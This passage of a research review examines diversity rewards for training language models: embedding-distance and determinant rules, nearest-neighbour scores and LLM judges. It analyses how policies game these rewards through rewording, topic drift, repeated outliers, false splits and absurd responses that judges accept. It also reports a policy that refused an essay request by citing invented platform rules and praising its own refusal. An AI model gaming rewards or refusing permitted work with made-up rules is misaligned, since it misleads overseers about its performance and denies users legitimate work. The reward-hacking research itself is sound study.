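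Encoders that all aim to represent meaning can also disagree. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences covering between 10 and 50 topics. They tested whether average pairwise distance, the quantity behind the standard embedding reward, ranked the sets by number of topics. It did so reasonably well with the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but poorly with MiniLM and with e5-mistral-7b, which is similar in size to Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With e5-mistral-7b, however, average pairwise distance was good at detecting how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics.

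Ba and colleagues compared five encoders with human ratings of diversity. People had rated sets of ten model-written responses on a five-point scale. For story completions, 118 of the 203 sets contained exact duplicates, and the number of unique responses in a set correlated with its rating at 0.82. A measure can therefore appear to agree with people largely because it detects repeated text.

Ba and colleagues then looked only at the 85 story sets without duplicates. They tested five encoders with four diversity scores computed from the embeddings, none of which was the average cosine distance. Correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.53 to 0.63, so the scores accounted for at most about 40% of the variation in the ratings. Qwen3-Embedding-4B did best on all four scores, slightly ahead of its 8-billion-parameter version, and all-mpnet did worst. With 85 sets, each correlation has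 a standard error of about 0.07, so the order of the encoders is very uncertain.

In mathematics, changing the encoder didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues repeated their test on sets of solutions with four more encoders, including two designed for computer code. Cosine distance still did much worse once both sets contained several approaches.

One of the four was bge-m3, which Cao and colleagues had used successfully in HDPO. They used it to compare short outlines, which leave out much of the text that full solutions share. That may be why embedding distance was more useful there.

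## How policies exploit the geometry of embedding rewards

A developer has to turn the distances between answers into a reward. Some ways of doing so favor copies or irrelevant text even when the encoder makes no mistakes.

### Four ways to turn distances into a reward

*Mean pairwise distance* is the average cosine distance over all pairs of answers in a group. The standard embedding reward applies the same idea to a single rollout. Su, Wegmann and colleagues call mean pairwise distance the most commonly used embedding measure of diversity, but several alternatives did better in their tests.

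*Nearest-neighbour distance* ignores every other answer except the closest one:

score = smallest cosine distance to any other rollout in the group

*Forty Shades of Blue* bases its diversity reward on this distance. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) averages the same distance over a set of ideas to measure local redundancy, and also uses mean pairwise distance.

The *determinant* rule starts from the similarity matrix L, a table of the cosine similarities between all the answers in a group. For two answers with similarity c, the determinant of L is 1 − c², which is 0 for copies and 1 for vectors at right angles. For larger groups, it is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the answers' vectors. In an example from *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), three versions of quicksort have nearly parallel vectors and span almost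 no volume, while three different sorting algorithms span a large one. DQO uses log det(L + I), where adding the identity matrix I raises each diagonal entry from 1 to 2.

*Average similarity to past outputs* compares an answer with everything the policy has produced so far:

score = −(sum of cosine similarities to all past outputs) / (number of past outputs)

### When copies score higher than distinct answers

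The table applies the three group-based rules to invented groups of four answers, each represented by a vector of length 1.

| Group of four answers | Mean pairwise distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance | det(L) | det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs, at right angles to each other | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.0 |
| Four distinct answers, every pair with cosine 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 11.8 |
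| The same, but with one answer at right angles to the rest | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 13.5 |
| Four answers, all at right angles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16.0 |

Mean pairwise distance gives the two identical pairs a higher score than the four distinct answers. Two of the six pairwise distances in the group with identical pairs are 0 and the other four are 1, so the average is 0.67. The other rules score the distinct answers higher. Chen and colleagues chose the determinant because a few tight, widely separated clusters can have a high average distance.

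The weakness follows from a formula. For n vectors of length 1:

mean pairwise distance = (n² − squared length of the vectors' sum) / (n(n − 1))

The score depends only on the sum of the vectors, so two groups with the same sum get the same score, however many copies one contains.

Repeating answers doesn't always score higher. Four answers at right angles score 1.00, well above the identical pairs. A policy that splits evenly between two answers at a distance D averages D/2, because half of its pairs are identical. A policy that spreads evenly over ten answers, each at a distance d from the others, averages 0.9d. The two-answer policy scores higher only if D is more than 1.8 times d, so the risk of gaming is greatest when two acceptable answers are much farther apart than the rest.

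*DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related rule with the same flaw. It divides each rollout's reward by the sum of its similarities to every rollout in the group, including itself. If every answer would otherwise earn 1, each answer in the group of identical pairs gets 0.5, and each answer in the group of four distinct answers gets 0.4. An answer whose embedding is at right angles to all the others keeps its full reward.

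Despite the flaw, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 56.7%, from 54.8% under GRPO. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also considered using a determinant but thought it would be too slow to scale. DQO's timings suggest that a determinant is fast enough for small groups, since a training step on mathematics took 36.2 seconds with DQO and 36.8 with GRPO.

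### Why changing the subject raises every score

In the table's third group, one answer has changed the subject. All the scores rise, including both determinants.

Answers to the same prompt share a subject, so their vectors have a component in common. In the group of four distinct answers, each vector can be half subject and half its own content, measured by squared length. If the answers' own content is unrelated, the shared half still gives every pair a cosine of 0.5, so they are only 0.5 apart. An answer that drops the subject loses the shared component and moves to a distance of 1 from all the others. An answer that keeps the subject but uses a new method changes only its own half, so its vector usually can't move as far.

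As the last row of the table shows, both determinants reach their maximum when all the answers' embeddings are at right angles, which is difficult to achieve if the answers all address the same prompt.

Something outside the diversity measure therefore has to discourage drift. In DQO's theory, diversity depends on the directions of the answers' vectors, while an answer's quality and its probability under the original model determine the length of its vector. The ideal policy favors groups of answers whose vectors span a large volume. If an off-topic answer gets a low quality score, its vector is shorter and adds less volume.

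In the example, changing the subject multiplies det(L) by 1.6. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, training favors changing the subject unless that lowers the quality score by at least 0.47 times the diversity weight. An outcome reward doesn't fall when irrelevant text follows a correct answer, and DQO's policy gamed its reward on GSM8K by adding such text.

### Which cities the policy recommended

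Chen and colleagues compared the mean and the determinant in their city-recommendation experiment and sampled 100 recommendations from each trained policy. The last column gives the chance that two of the recommendations name different cities, calculated from their counts.

| Training | Cities recommended, out of 100 | Chance that two differ |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 6% |
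| DQO with mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 63% |
| DQO with the determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 71% |

The results match the geometric prediction. With mean pairwise distance, two cities account for 85 of the 100 recommendations, while the determinant produces eleven cities. The gain can't come from rewording, because the comparison counts city names.

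The determinant's advantage is smaller than its count of eleven cities suggests. Three of those cities make up 86 of its recommendations, and seven appear only once. Mean pairwise distance had already achieved most of the improvement over GRPO.

It is also uncertain whether clustering explains the difference. New Orleans and Asheville are both in the southern United States, so they aren't an obvious pair of extremes. Chen and colleagues don't report how far apart the encoder placed them. The training algorithm may be part of the cause, since plain GRPO cancels some of a pairwise bonus, and mean distance did preserve variety under Gao and colleagues' corrected algorithm.

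### What the identity matrix prevents

DQO's reward would be unusable without the identity matrix. A group with two identical answers would have a determinant of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one pair of copies would outweigh any difference in quality. Including the identity matrix keeps the logarithm between 0 and the number of answers.

DQO also gives each rollout credit for what it adds to the group:

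diversity score = α × log [det(L + I) for the whole group / det(L + I) without this rollout]

Here α is the diversity weight. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes DQO as giving every response in a group the same reward. That description fits DQO's original objective, but Chen and colleagues replaced it with this version to make training more stable. With α = 1, an answer in the identical pairs scores 0.41, one of the four distinct answers scores 0.56, and the off-topic answer scores 0.69, the highest score the formula allows.

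Chen and colleagues then varied the weight of the identity matrix on Dolly, a set of general instructions. Distinct-1 is the share of unique words across ten responses, and a reward model scores quality. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much more diversity reward an answer in a group of two earns when it is unrelated to the other answer than when it copies it.

| Diversity weight | Identity weight | Distinct-1 | Quality, one response | Quality, best of ten | Unrelated answer's gain over a copy |
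|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 6.56 | 8.74 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 6.72 | 8.90 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 3.44 | 6.38 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 6.04 | 8.75 | 0.88 |

Halving the identity weight increased variety without lowering quality. Cutting it to 0.1 doubled distinct-1 but nearly halved the quality score. At that weight, even the best of ten responses scored below the average single response from the normal setting. The normal setting scored 6.56 in this comparison but 5.92 in the paper's main results, so these scores are safer to compare with one another than with figures elsewhere in the paper.

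The calculated gains suggest why quality collapsed. During training, Chen and colleagues divide the quality reward by its observed maximum, so the best answers receive a quality reward of about 1. An answer gains more, 1.75, by being unrelated to the other answer.

On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues raised the diversity weight to 5 without harm when they kept the identity weight at 1. When they left the diversity weight at 1 and cut the identity weight to 0.1, accuracy on a single attempt fell by three points, although success over ten attempts rose by almost as much. This is probably because correct solutions to an easy problem resemble one another, so a severe penalty for resemblance discourages correct solutions.

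### How the determinant rewards rewording

The determinant is most sensitive to small differences between nearly identical answers, and rewording produces such differences. The next table uses invented cosines to show how much each score increases at each step as one of two answers moves away from the other.

| Change in the answer | Cosine distance | log det(L + I) | log det(L + 0.1 × I) |
|---|---|---|---|
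| Exact copy to reworded copy (cosine 1 to 0.95) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Reworded copy to different answer (0.95 to 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.19 | 1.14 |
| Different answer to unrelated text (0.5 to 0) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

Moving from a different answer to unrelated text accounts for half of the total increase under cosine distance but 22% under DQO's normal rule, so the determinant makes topic drift relatively less attractive. But the share for rewording a copy rises from 5% to 11%, and to 22% with an identity weight of 0.1.

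A policy can therefore avoid much of the penalty for copying by rewording its solutions. This may help explain why Lee and colleagues found that DQO preserved approaches no more reliably than plain GRPO, even though the determinant severely penalizes exact copies. They also found that the encoder often places a reworded solution farther from the original than a solution that uses a new method, and no rule based on the same similarities can correct that error.

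DQO's results on ordinary tasks can't show how much of its variety is rewording. Chen and colleagues tested it on instructions, news summaries, short stories and grade-school mathematics, using models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Except for a language-model judge, all their diversity measures count words or word sequences, and rewording changes those counts too.

The quality of the best of ten responses is more informative because it rises only if some of the extra variety is useful. On Dolly, it was 8.74 with DQO and 8.39 with training for quality alone. It was 8.50 with a method that favors responses to which the policy assigns low probability, and 7.70 with a method that rewards unpredictable word choices.

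On GSM8K, however, rewarding unpredictable word choices, which doesn't require embeddings, did slightly better than DQO over ten attempts (92.6% against 91.2%). Favoring unlikely responses produced by far the most varied wording there, with 86% of four-word sequences distinct, but only 80.4% success over ten attempts. DQO was the only one of the three methods that did well on both tasks. Changing its encoder made little difference, with three encoders scoring between 90.4% and 91.2% over ten attempts on GSM8K.

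### How long a policy can repeat one outlier

A policy that finds one profitable off-topic answer will produce it more often, and the reward rule determines when repetition stops paying.

Suppose that answers in a group of eight are normally 0.5 apart, and that an off-topic answer is at a distance of 1 from all of them. If quality is equal, the off-topic answer scores higher under mean distance until three of the eight answers are copies of it, when the copies and the normal answers all score 0.71. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, a second copy reduces both copies' scores to 0, while the normal answers still score 0.5. Under DQO's rule, two copies also score lower than the normal answers, at 0.41 against 0.52.

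None of the three group-based rules compares answers with those from earlier training steps, so an outlier that appears once per group can earn the full bonus every time. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *DiveR-CT* that comparing answers with all past outputs doesn't solve this if the rule averages over them, because repetition barely lowers the bonus as the history grows.

They consider a policy that has produced t outputs and then nearly copies the latest one. The earlier outputs are about as similar to the copy as they were to the original. The only new comparison is between the copy and the original, and its weight in the average is 1/(t + 1). The copy's reward can therefore be at most 2/(t + 1) lower than the original's. After 10,000 outputs, that is about 0.0002.

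For example, suppose the policy finds an outlier whose average similarity to 10,000 past outputs is 0.1, which gives a reward of −0.1. After 16 exact copies, the average similarity is only 0.101. The policy would have to produce 8,000 copies to raise it to 0.5. Meanwhile, the outlier may continue to get a higher reward than any new output, so training does little to move the policy away from it.

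Zhao and colleagues instead average over only the k most similar past outputs, with k = 16. Suppose the outlier's 16 nearest neighbours start with an average similarity to it of 0.4. Each copy of the outlier replaces one of these neighbours. After eight copies the average similarity is about 0.7, and after 16 it is 1, the worst possible score. The length of the history no longer matters, because the rule always compares an answer with 16 others.

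This discourages repeating an outlier but not finding a new one. An answer about a subject the policy has never mentioned is far from even its nearest neighbours, so the policy could keep earning the reward by moving from one irrelevant subject to the next.

*GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, limits this by multiplying an image's advantage by its nearest-neighbour distance only if the advantage is already positive. An image that scores below its group's average for quality therefore gains nothing from being unusual. Irrelevant content would still benefit if the quality score failed to penalize it.

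The nearest-neighbour rule can also penalize a real discovery. Suppose four of six correct rollouts are rewordings of a common method, each 0.05 from the others. The remaining two are identical solutions by a new method, 0.3 from the rest. The rewordings score 0.05 each, and the two new solutions score 0 because they match each other. If all six have the same quality reward and the developer adds these scores to it, training reinforces the rewordings and discourages the new method. Mean distance scores the new method higher, at 0.24 against 0.15 for the common one, and so does DQO's rule, at 0.32 against 0.24.

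## What policies learn from a judge's errors and tastes

A judge that reads answers directly avoids the geometric problems of embeddings, but its verdicts can still reflect errors, such as a false split, or taste, a stable preference for a certain kind of writing. Taste is harder to correct because there are no facts to check an originality rating against.

A judge that sorts answers by approach mainly risks making errors, but one that rates how original each answer is can also have tastes that could reduce variety. If it rates dark, lyrical prose as the most original, every rollout scores better by being dark and lyrical, and the group moves towards one style.

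### Which error a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues base their prediction of the first exploit on a pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of times in one training step that the judge wrongly rewards it:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses that show the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

One study examined judges of correctness, which compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the reference answer. Some accept absurd responses. One judge accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%.

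Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted 14 such patterns. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced the patterns unprompted only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they fine-tuned it on examples that included each pattern at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They then measured how often it produced them. They recorded every exposure score before training the policy on the judge's verdicts.

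The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone correctly identified that pattern in 6 of these runs, and the policy's habits alone did so in 2. The policy never learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Before it learned to exploit a pattern, between 234 and 804 responses containing that pattern had been rewarded, so it usually exploited the pattern that was rewarded fastest.

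A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original model in only one of three.

Policies exploited the judges only on hard problems. Early in those runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses, so an accepted trick scored well above the rest of its group and received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

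Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block the exploited pattern in two runs, but the policy began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

### From wrong answers to false splits

The same calculation suggests which false splits a policy would find first. This is an inference, because Lyu and colleagues tested judges of correctness, not diversity. The habits and rates below are invented, and each step has 256 correct rollouts.

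| Habit | Share of rollouts | How often the judge splits it off | False splits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a "Verification" section | 4% | 60% | 6.1 |
| Writing the solution as a dialogue | 0.1% | 100% | 0.3 |

A developer who looked only for the judge's worst error would fix how it handles dialogues, even though training would reward the verification section 24 times as often as dialogues.

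The reward for exploiting a false split can disappear as more rollouts do it, unlike the reward for a wrongly accepted answer. A judge that accepts "{" rewards it even if all eight rollouts contain nothing else. If a diversity judge separates solutions into two clusters by whether they include a verification section, those with the section gain only while they are in the smaller cluster. Once four of eight rollouts include it, the clusters are equal and the gain is gone. A habit with endless variations, such as inventing new headings each time, would have no such limit if the judge treated every variation as a new approach.

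The effect of difficulty might also be reversed. An added diversity bonus matters most in groups where every rollout is correct, and these groups are most common on easy problems. False splits would then matter most on problems the policy already solves.

### Habits that accompany good answers

A policy also finds a judge's preference more easily if the preferred habit tends to accompany good answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) showed this by building known preferences into a reward. One judge scored each response against a list of criteria. A second judge added 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a required layout.

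They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. The odds ratio in the table describes responses from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
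| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy first exploited the features most associated with success. There were only six runs, but the relationship held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. In two further runs, the policy never exploited the preference, which was for blessings in the instruction task and for layout in the medical one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced those features too rarely.

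A likely explanation is that training for quality also spreads traits that happen to accompany it, as Soubki and colleagues described. The riskiest habits for a diversity judge in mathematics may therefore be those of careful solutions, such as checking the result or organizing the work under headings. Rewarding correctness would make these habits more common, giving the judge more chances to mistake them for new approaches.

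Once a policy found one of the judge's preferences, it exploited that preference faster when the feature was easier to produce. When asked directly, the model included the particular words every time but produced the layout only 66% of the time. The layout habit also spread much more slowly than the others.

Exploiting the preferences lowered performance on the task. The policy rewarded for praising itself scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, while one trained without that bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising policy scored higher, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors similar habits.

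### Exploits that fool several judges

Checking a policy with a second judge helps only if the two judges have different weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit that worked on three judges.

Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned to from examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores and had gpt-oss-120b rate the policies' responses.

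Policies trained with the immediate judges soon earned nearly perfect scores from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Training with a larger judge only delayed this. Scoring with gpt-oss-120b revealed the problem because the exploits these policies had found didn't work on it.

Both scores rose with the reasoning judges, but when Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of the policies trained with these judges, they found the same trick throughout. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, claiming that platform rules prohibited it from writing text. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a rule against that exact request. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this trick, but the model still gave such responses high scores.

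The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. It worked even though GPT-4.1 judged different prompts and compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for responses from Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5.

Agreement between judges on ordinary responses didn't predict which exploits would transfer. The table gives each small judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 100 is perfect.

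| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Score from gpt-oss-120b late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | Fell |
| 4B, learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose, through the false refusals |
| 4B, learned to reason without those examples | 85.1 | Stayed low |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally often, but only the one trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning led to an exploit that also fooled gpt-oss-120b. Training on a judge's reasoning may copy its weaknesses too, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the exploit also fooled GPT-4.1, which supplied no training examples.

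These judges scored quality, so the experiment doesn't show that false splits transfer in the same way. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the in-loop and held-out judges did diverge. But the first experiment is still a reason to choose the checking judge carefully. For example, DARLING's mathematics classifier learned from labels by Llama-3.3-70B, so Llama would be a poor independent check on a policy trained with that classifier.

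### Do judges mistake odd prose for novel prose?

The best-known evidence that judges like strange writing comes from Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

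The models consistently rated nonsense above plain writing, even when they reasoned first. One highly rated passage includes "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. The later tests covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. After the first experiment, Heilig noticed GPT calling some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and suspected OpenAI had trained it to recognize them. If so, the models' ratings of familiar test phrases would be weak evidence of how they rate new ones.

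Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told AFP that people may not be so different. But a person usually overrates a pretentious sentence once, while a policy in training can submit thousands of variations to the same judge and keep whatever scores best.

An earlier experiment suggests a less harmful bias. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) compared ratings of everyday statements, motivational statements and impressive-sounding nonsense. The models ranked the three types in the same order as people, but GPT-4 rated all of them as more profound than people did. Uniform inflation of this kind would have no effect in GRPO, where a judge's taste affects training only if it raises the scores of some answers in a group more than others.

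Evidence from whole stories contradicts the idea that judges simply prefer oddity. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers and a language-model judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

| Quality rated | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
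|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers' ratings of the two sets did not differ significantly on any of these qualities, but the judge rated the AI stories higher on all four. Its ratings of the human stories hardly matched the readers' ratings, with correlations of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

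The judge also tended to give lower scores to stories with less predictable wording, especially for novelty and originality. AI text is usually more predictable, so the judge's preference for AI stories could explain part of this. Either way, training a policy on these ratings would tend to favor conventional prose over bizarre prose. The policy might learn nothing from the originality scores, though, because the judge gave every AI story a 5.

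The older measures did no better. Tutone and colleagues found that the Creativity Index, which is based on how much of a text's wording already exists elsewhere, correlated only 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity. Stories whose sentences had more widely separated embeddings tended to receive slightly lower creativity ratings, perhaps because they were less coherent.

Heilig's results and these can both be right if judges respond more to conventional signs of literary writing than to improbable wording. A void and a fluorescent hum are strange together, but each is a familiar way to signal seriousness. *What is Good?* (2026) found that two models' ratings of literary quality depended much more on structure and voice than on vocabulary alone. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that training leads models to write kitsch, and report that readers find AI stories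 kitschier than human ones. A policy that learned such a taste would write mannered, repetitive prose rather than increasingly strange prose.

### What judges miss when a phrase doesn't fit

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied novelty most closely, in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They asked 26 professional writers to assess phrases in passages by people and by language models. The writers marked whether each phrase made sense on its own, fitted its context and was novel. A phrase counted as creative only if it passed all three tests.

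Rare wording was a weak sign of creativity. When the writers judged phrases from the quarter with the rarest word sequences, they did not count them as creative about 91% of the time. A quarter of the creative phrases had more common wording than average, such as "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". In passages by two open models, rarer phrases were also less likely to fit their context, but human writing showed no such relationship. Rewarding rare word sequences could therefore push a model towards phrases that don't fit their context.

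Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the same phrases as the writers. They used the F1 score, which is 100 if a model marks exactly the phrases the writers marked and falls with every miss and false alarm. GPT-5 scored 41 at finding novel phrases, compared with 10 for random guessing. It scored only 13.5 at finding phrases that didn't fit, compared with 2.3 for guessing. The writers often disagreed with one another, so no model could have come near 100.

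They also applied GPT-5 to a separate set of passages that expert writers had compared in pairs. The number of novel phrases it found per word predicted the experts' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index did. Its count of phrases that didn't fit was unrelated to the experts' preferences.

This supports using a judge instead of an n-gram measure, but it also shows how a policy could be rewarded for odd prose. Suppose a developer rewards novel phrases and penalizes phrases that don't fit. The judge would detect the first kind much better than the second, so a striking phrase that makes no sense in context could earn the reward and escape the penalty. One of GPT-5's own passages describes someone speaking "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is unusual, but the writers thought it didn't work in context.

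### Has a taste for novelty changed a policy's style?

None of these studies includes a training run in which a novelty judge made a policy's style odder. Heilig, Tutone and colleagues, and Saakyan and colleagues all tested judges on finished texts. The closest documented case used a different reward.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward for playful language, which unintentionally encouraged mentions of these creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to score responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other responses to the same problem.

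The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward never applied to responses written without them. OpenAI thinks that training later models on earlier models' responses then reinforced the habit.

A single mention of a goblin can make a response more playful, but a reward that scores each response separately can't detect when the same joke recurs across many of them. A judge that rates novelty one answer at a time would also miss the repetition, because it would not take into account that an original-seeming image had already been used a thousand times.

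Training with a judge doesn't always end this way. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings, using a judge's verdict of good or bad as the reward. Human experts rated 57.6% of the model's greetings for common occasions as excellent before training and 95.0% after. The judge's own figure after training was 96.6%, so its ratings had not visibly diverged from the experts'.

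That judge accepted about 27% of the poor greetings in a test set of 2,000, a figure inferred from its reported accuracy. The policy apparently found no easy way to exploit these errors. But greetings are short, and creativity made up only 30% of the criteria, alongside language, emotion, cultural fit and content. We therefore can't tell from these results what would happen with longer texts or with a judge that scores only novelty.

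### Rewarding different kinds of story

A developer can reward diversity without asking a judge how novel each story is. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* uses a judge to label each story by genre, style and tone, and rewards a balanced mix of labels. The labels cover nine genres, three styles (descriptive, action-focused and dialogue-heavy) and three tones (humorous, somber and neutral). Since style is one of the targets, retelling a story mostly in dialogue doesn't game the reward.

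For each set of labels, the reward depends on how evenly the stories in a group are spread:

score = 1 − distance of the label's count from the nearest target / largest possible distance

With ten stories and three styles, the most even split is 4, 3 and 3, so the targets are 3 and 4. If eight stories are descriptive, one is action-focused and one is mostly dialogue, the descriptive count is 4 above its nearest target. The largest possible distance is 6, so each descriptive story scores 0.33. The other two styles each have a count 2 below the nearest target, so their stories score 0.67. A small further penalty applies when too many labels reach the same target.

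This design leaves little room for a judge's taste for oddity to affect the reward. A humorous story gets no extra reward for being wildly humorous, and a style is no longer rewarded once it becomes too common. The judge's labels are also reliable. It agreed with people 89.9% of the time, while people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time.

The fourth part of the diversity reward is easier to exploit. It favors stories whose named characters and places don't appear in the rest of the group. A story whose only name also appears in three of the other nine stories scores 0.13, while a story with entirely new names scores 1. Each part counts for a quarter of the diversity reward, so a policy could get that full quarter by changing the names and keeping the plot, even though *NoveltyBench* would count such stories as the same.

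The method trains the model on fiction, then applies the reward. In a comparison run, pairwise cosine distance replaced the label-based reward. The table shows the average number of genres, styles and tones among ten stories from Llama-3.1-8B, calculated from the reported shares. The cosine distances are scaled to half their usual values.

| Training | Genres, out of 9 | Styles, out of 3 | Tones, out of 3 | Cosine distance |
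|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.125 |
| Fiction only | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.174 |
| Fiction, then cosine distance | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.230 |
| Fiction, then label-based reward | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.226 |

The two rewards produced stories with almost the same cosine distance, but the judge labeled them very differently. Training on cosine distance added genres but removed the extra styles and tones that the model had gained from fiction. The label-based reward increased the variety of genres, styles and tones, which is partly expected because the table counts the same kinds of label that training rewarded.

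Human ratings provide a more independent test. Three people rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts from 1 to 5. The label-based method scored 3.87 for diversity and 4.02 for quality. DQO scored 2.82 and 4.01. DDPO, another diversity-training method, scored 2.95 and 1.79, even though it had the highest cosine distance of all the models. The raters didn't assess the cosine-distance version or the starting model, so their scores can't show how much of the improvement came from the labels and how much from the fiction.

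The quality gate in this method does little to maintain prose quality. It checks whether a story follows the prompt, reaches an ending and avoids comments about itself, and a story needs to meet only two of these three criteria. A separate penalty catches incoherent text, but overwrought writing could pass. The raters' quality scores suggest that the policy didn't drift far toward this style, perhaps because none of the labels rewarded such writing.

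## How to tell whether a gain in diversity is real

Studies of diversity rewards reach different conclusions partly because they check the trained policy in different ways. Some checks share errors with the reward, so a policy that games the reward also does well on the check. Others are independent of the reward but don't measure variety.

### When the test shares the reward's errors

An evaluation is circular if the measure used to score the finished policy makes the same mistakes as the measure used to train it. This happens when a developer uses one measure for both, but two different measures can also share mistakes because they were trained on the same data.

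DARLING's open-ended results have this problem. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels used to train the one that counts distinct answers for NoveltyBench. If those labels include few long answers that repeat a recommendation with new reasons, both classifiers may be unreliable on such answers, and DARLING's count of 5.49 distinct answers could include repeats that both wrongly treated as distinct. There is no direct evidence that it does, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the two classifiers make the same mistake.

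They also tested the policy on EQ-Bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played no part in training, rates creative writing. DARLING scored 905, compared with 659 for GRPO, and did best on originality and avoiding clichés. But these ratings measure the quality of the writing, so they can't show whether ten answers to the same prompt would differ.

DARLING's pass@k gains in mathematics are better evidence because they don't depend on either classifier, which removes the circularity. But it is still unclear whether pass@k measures diversity.

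### Which encoder scored MoDA?

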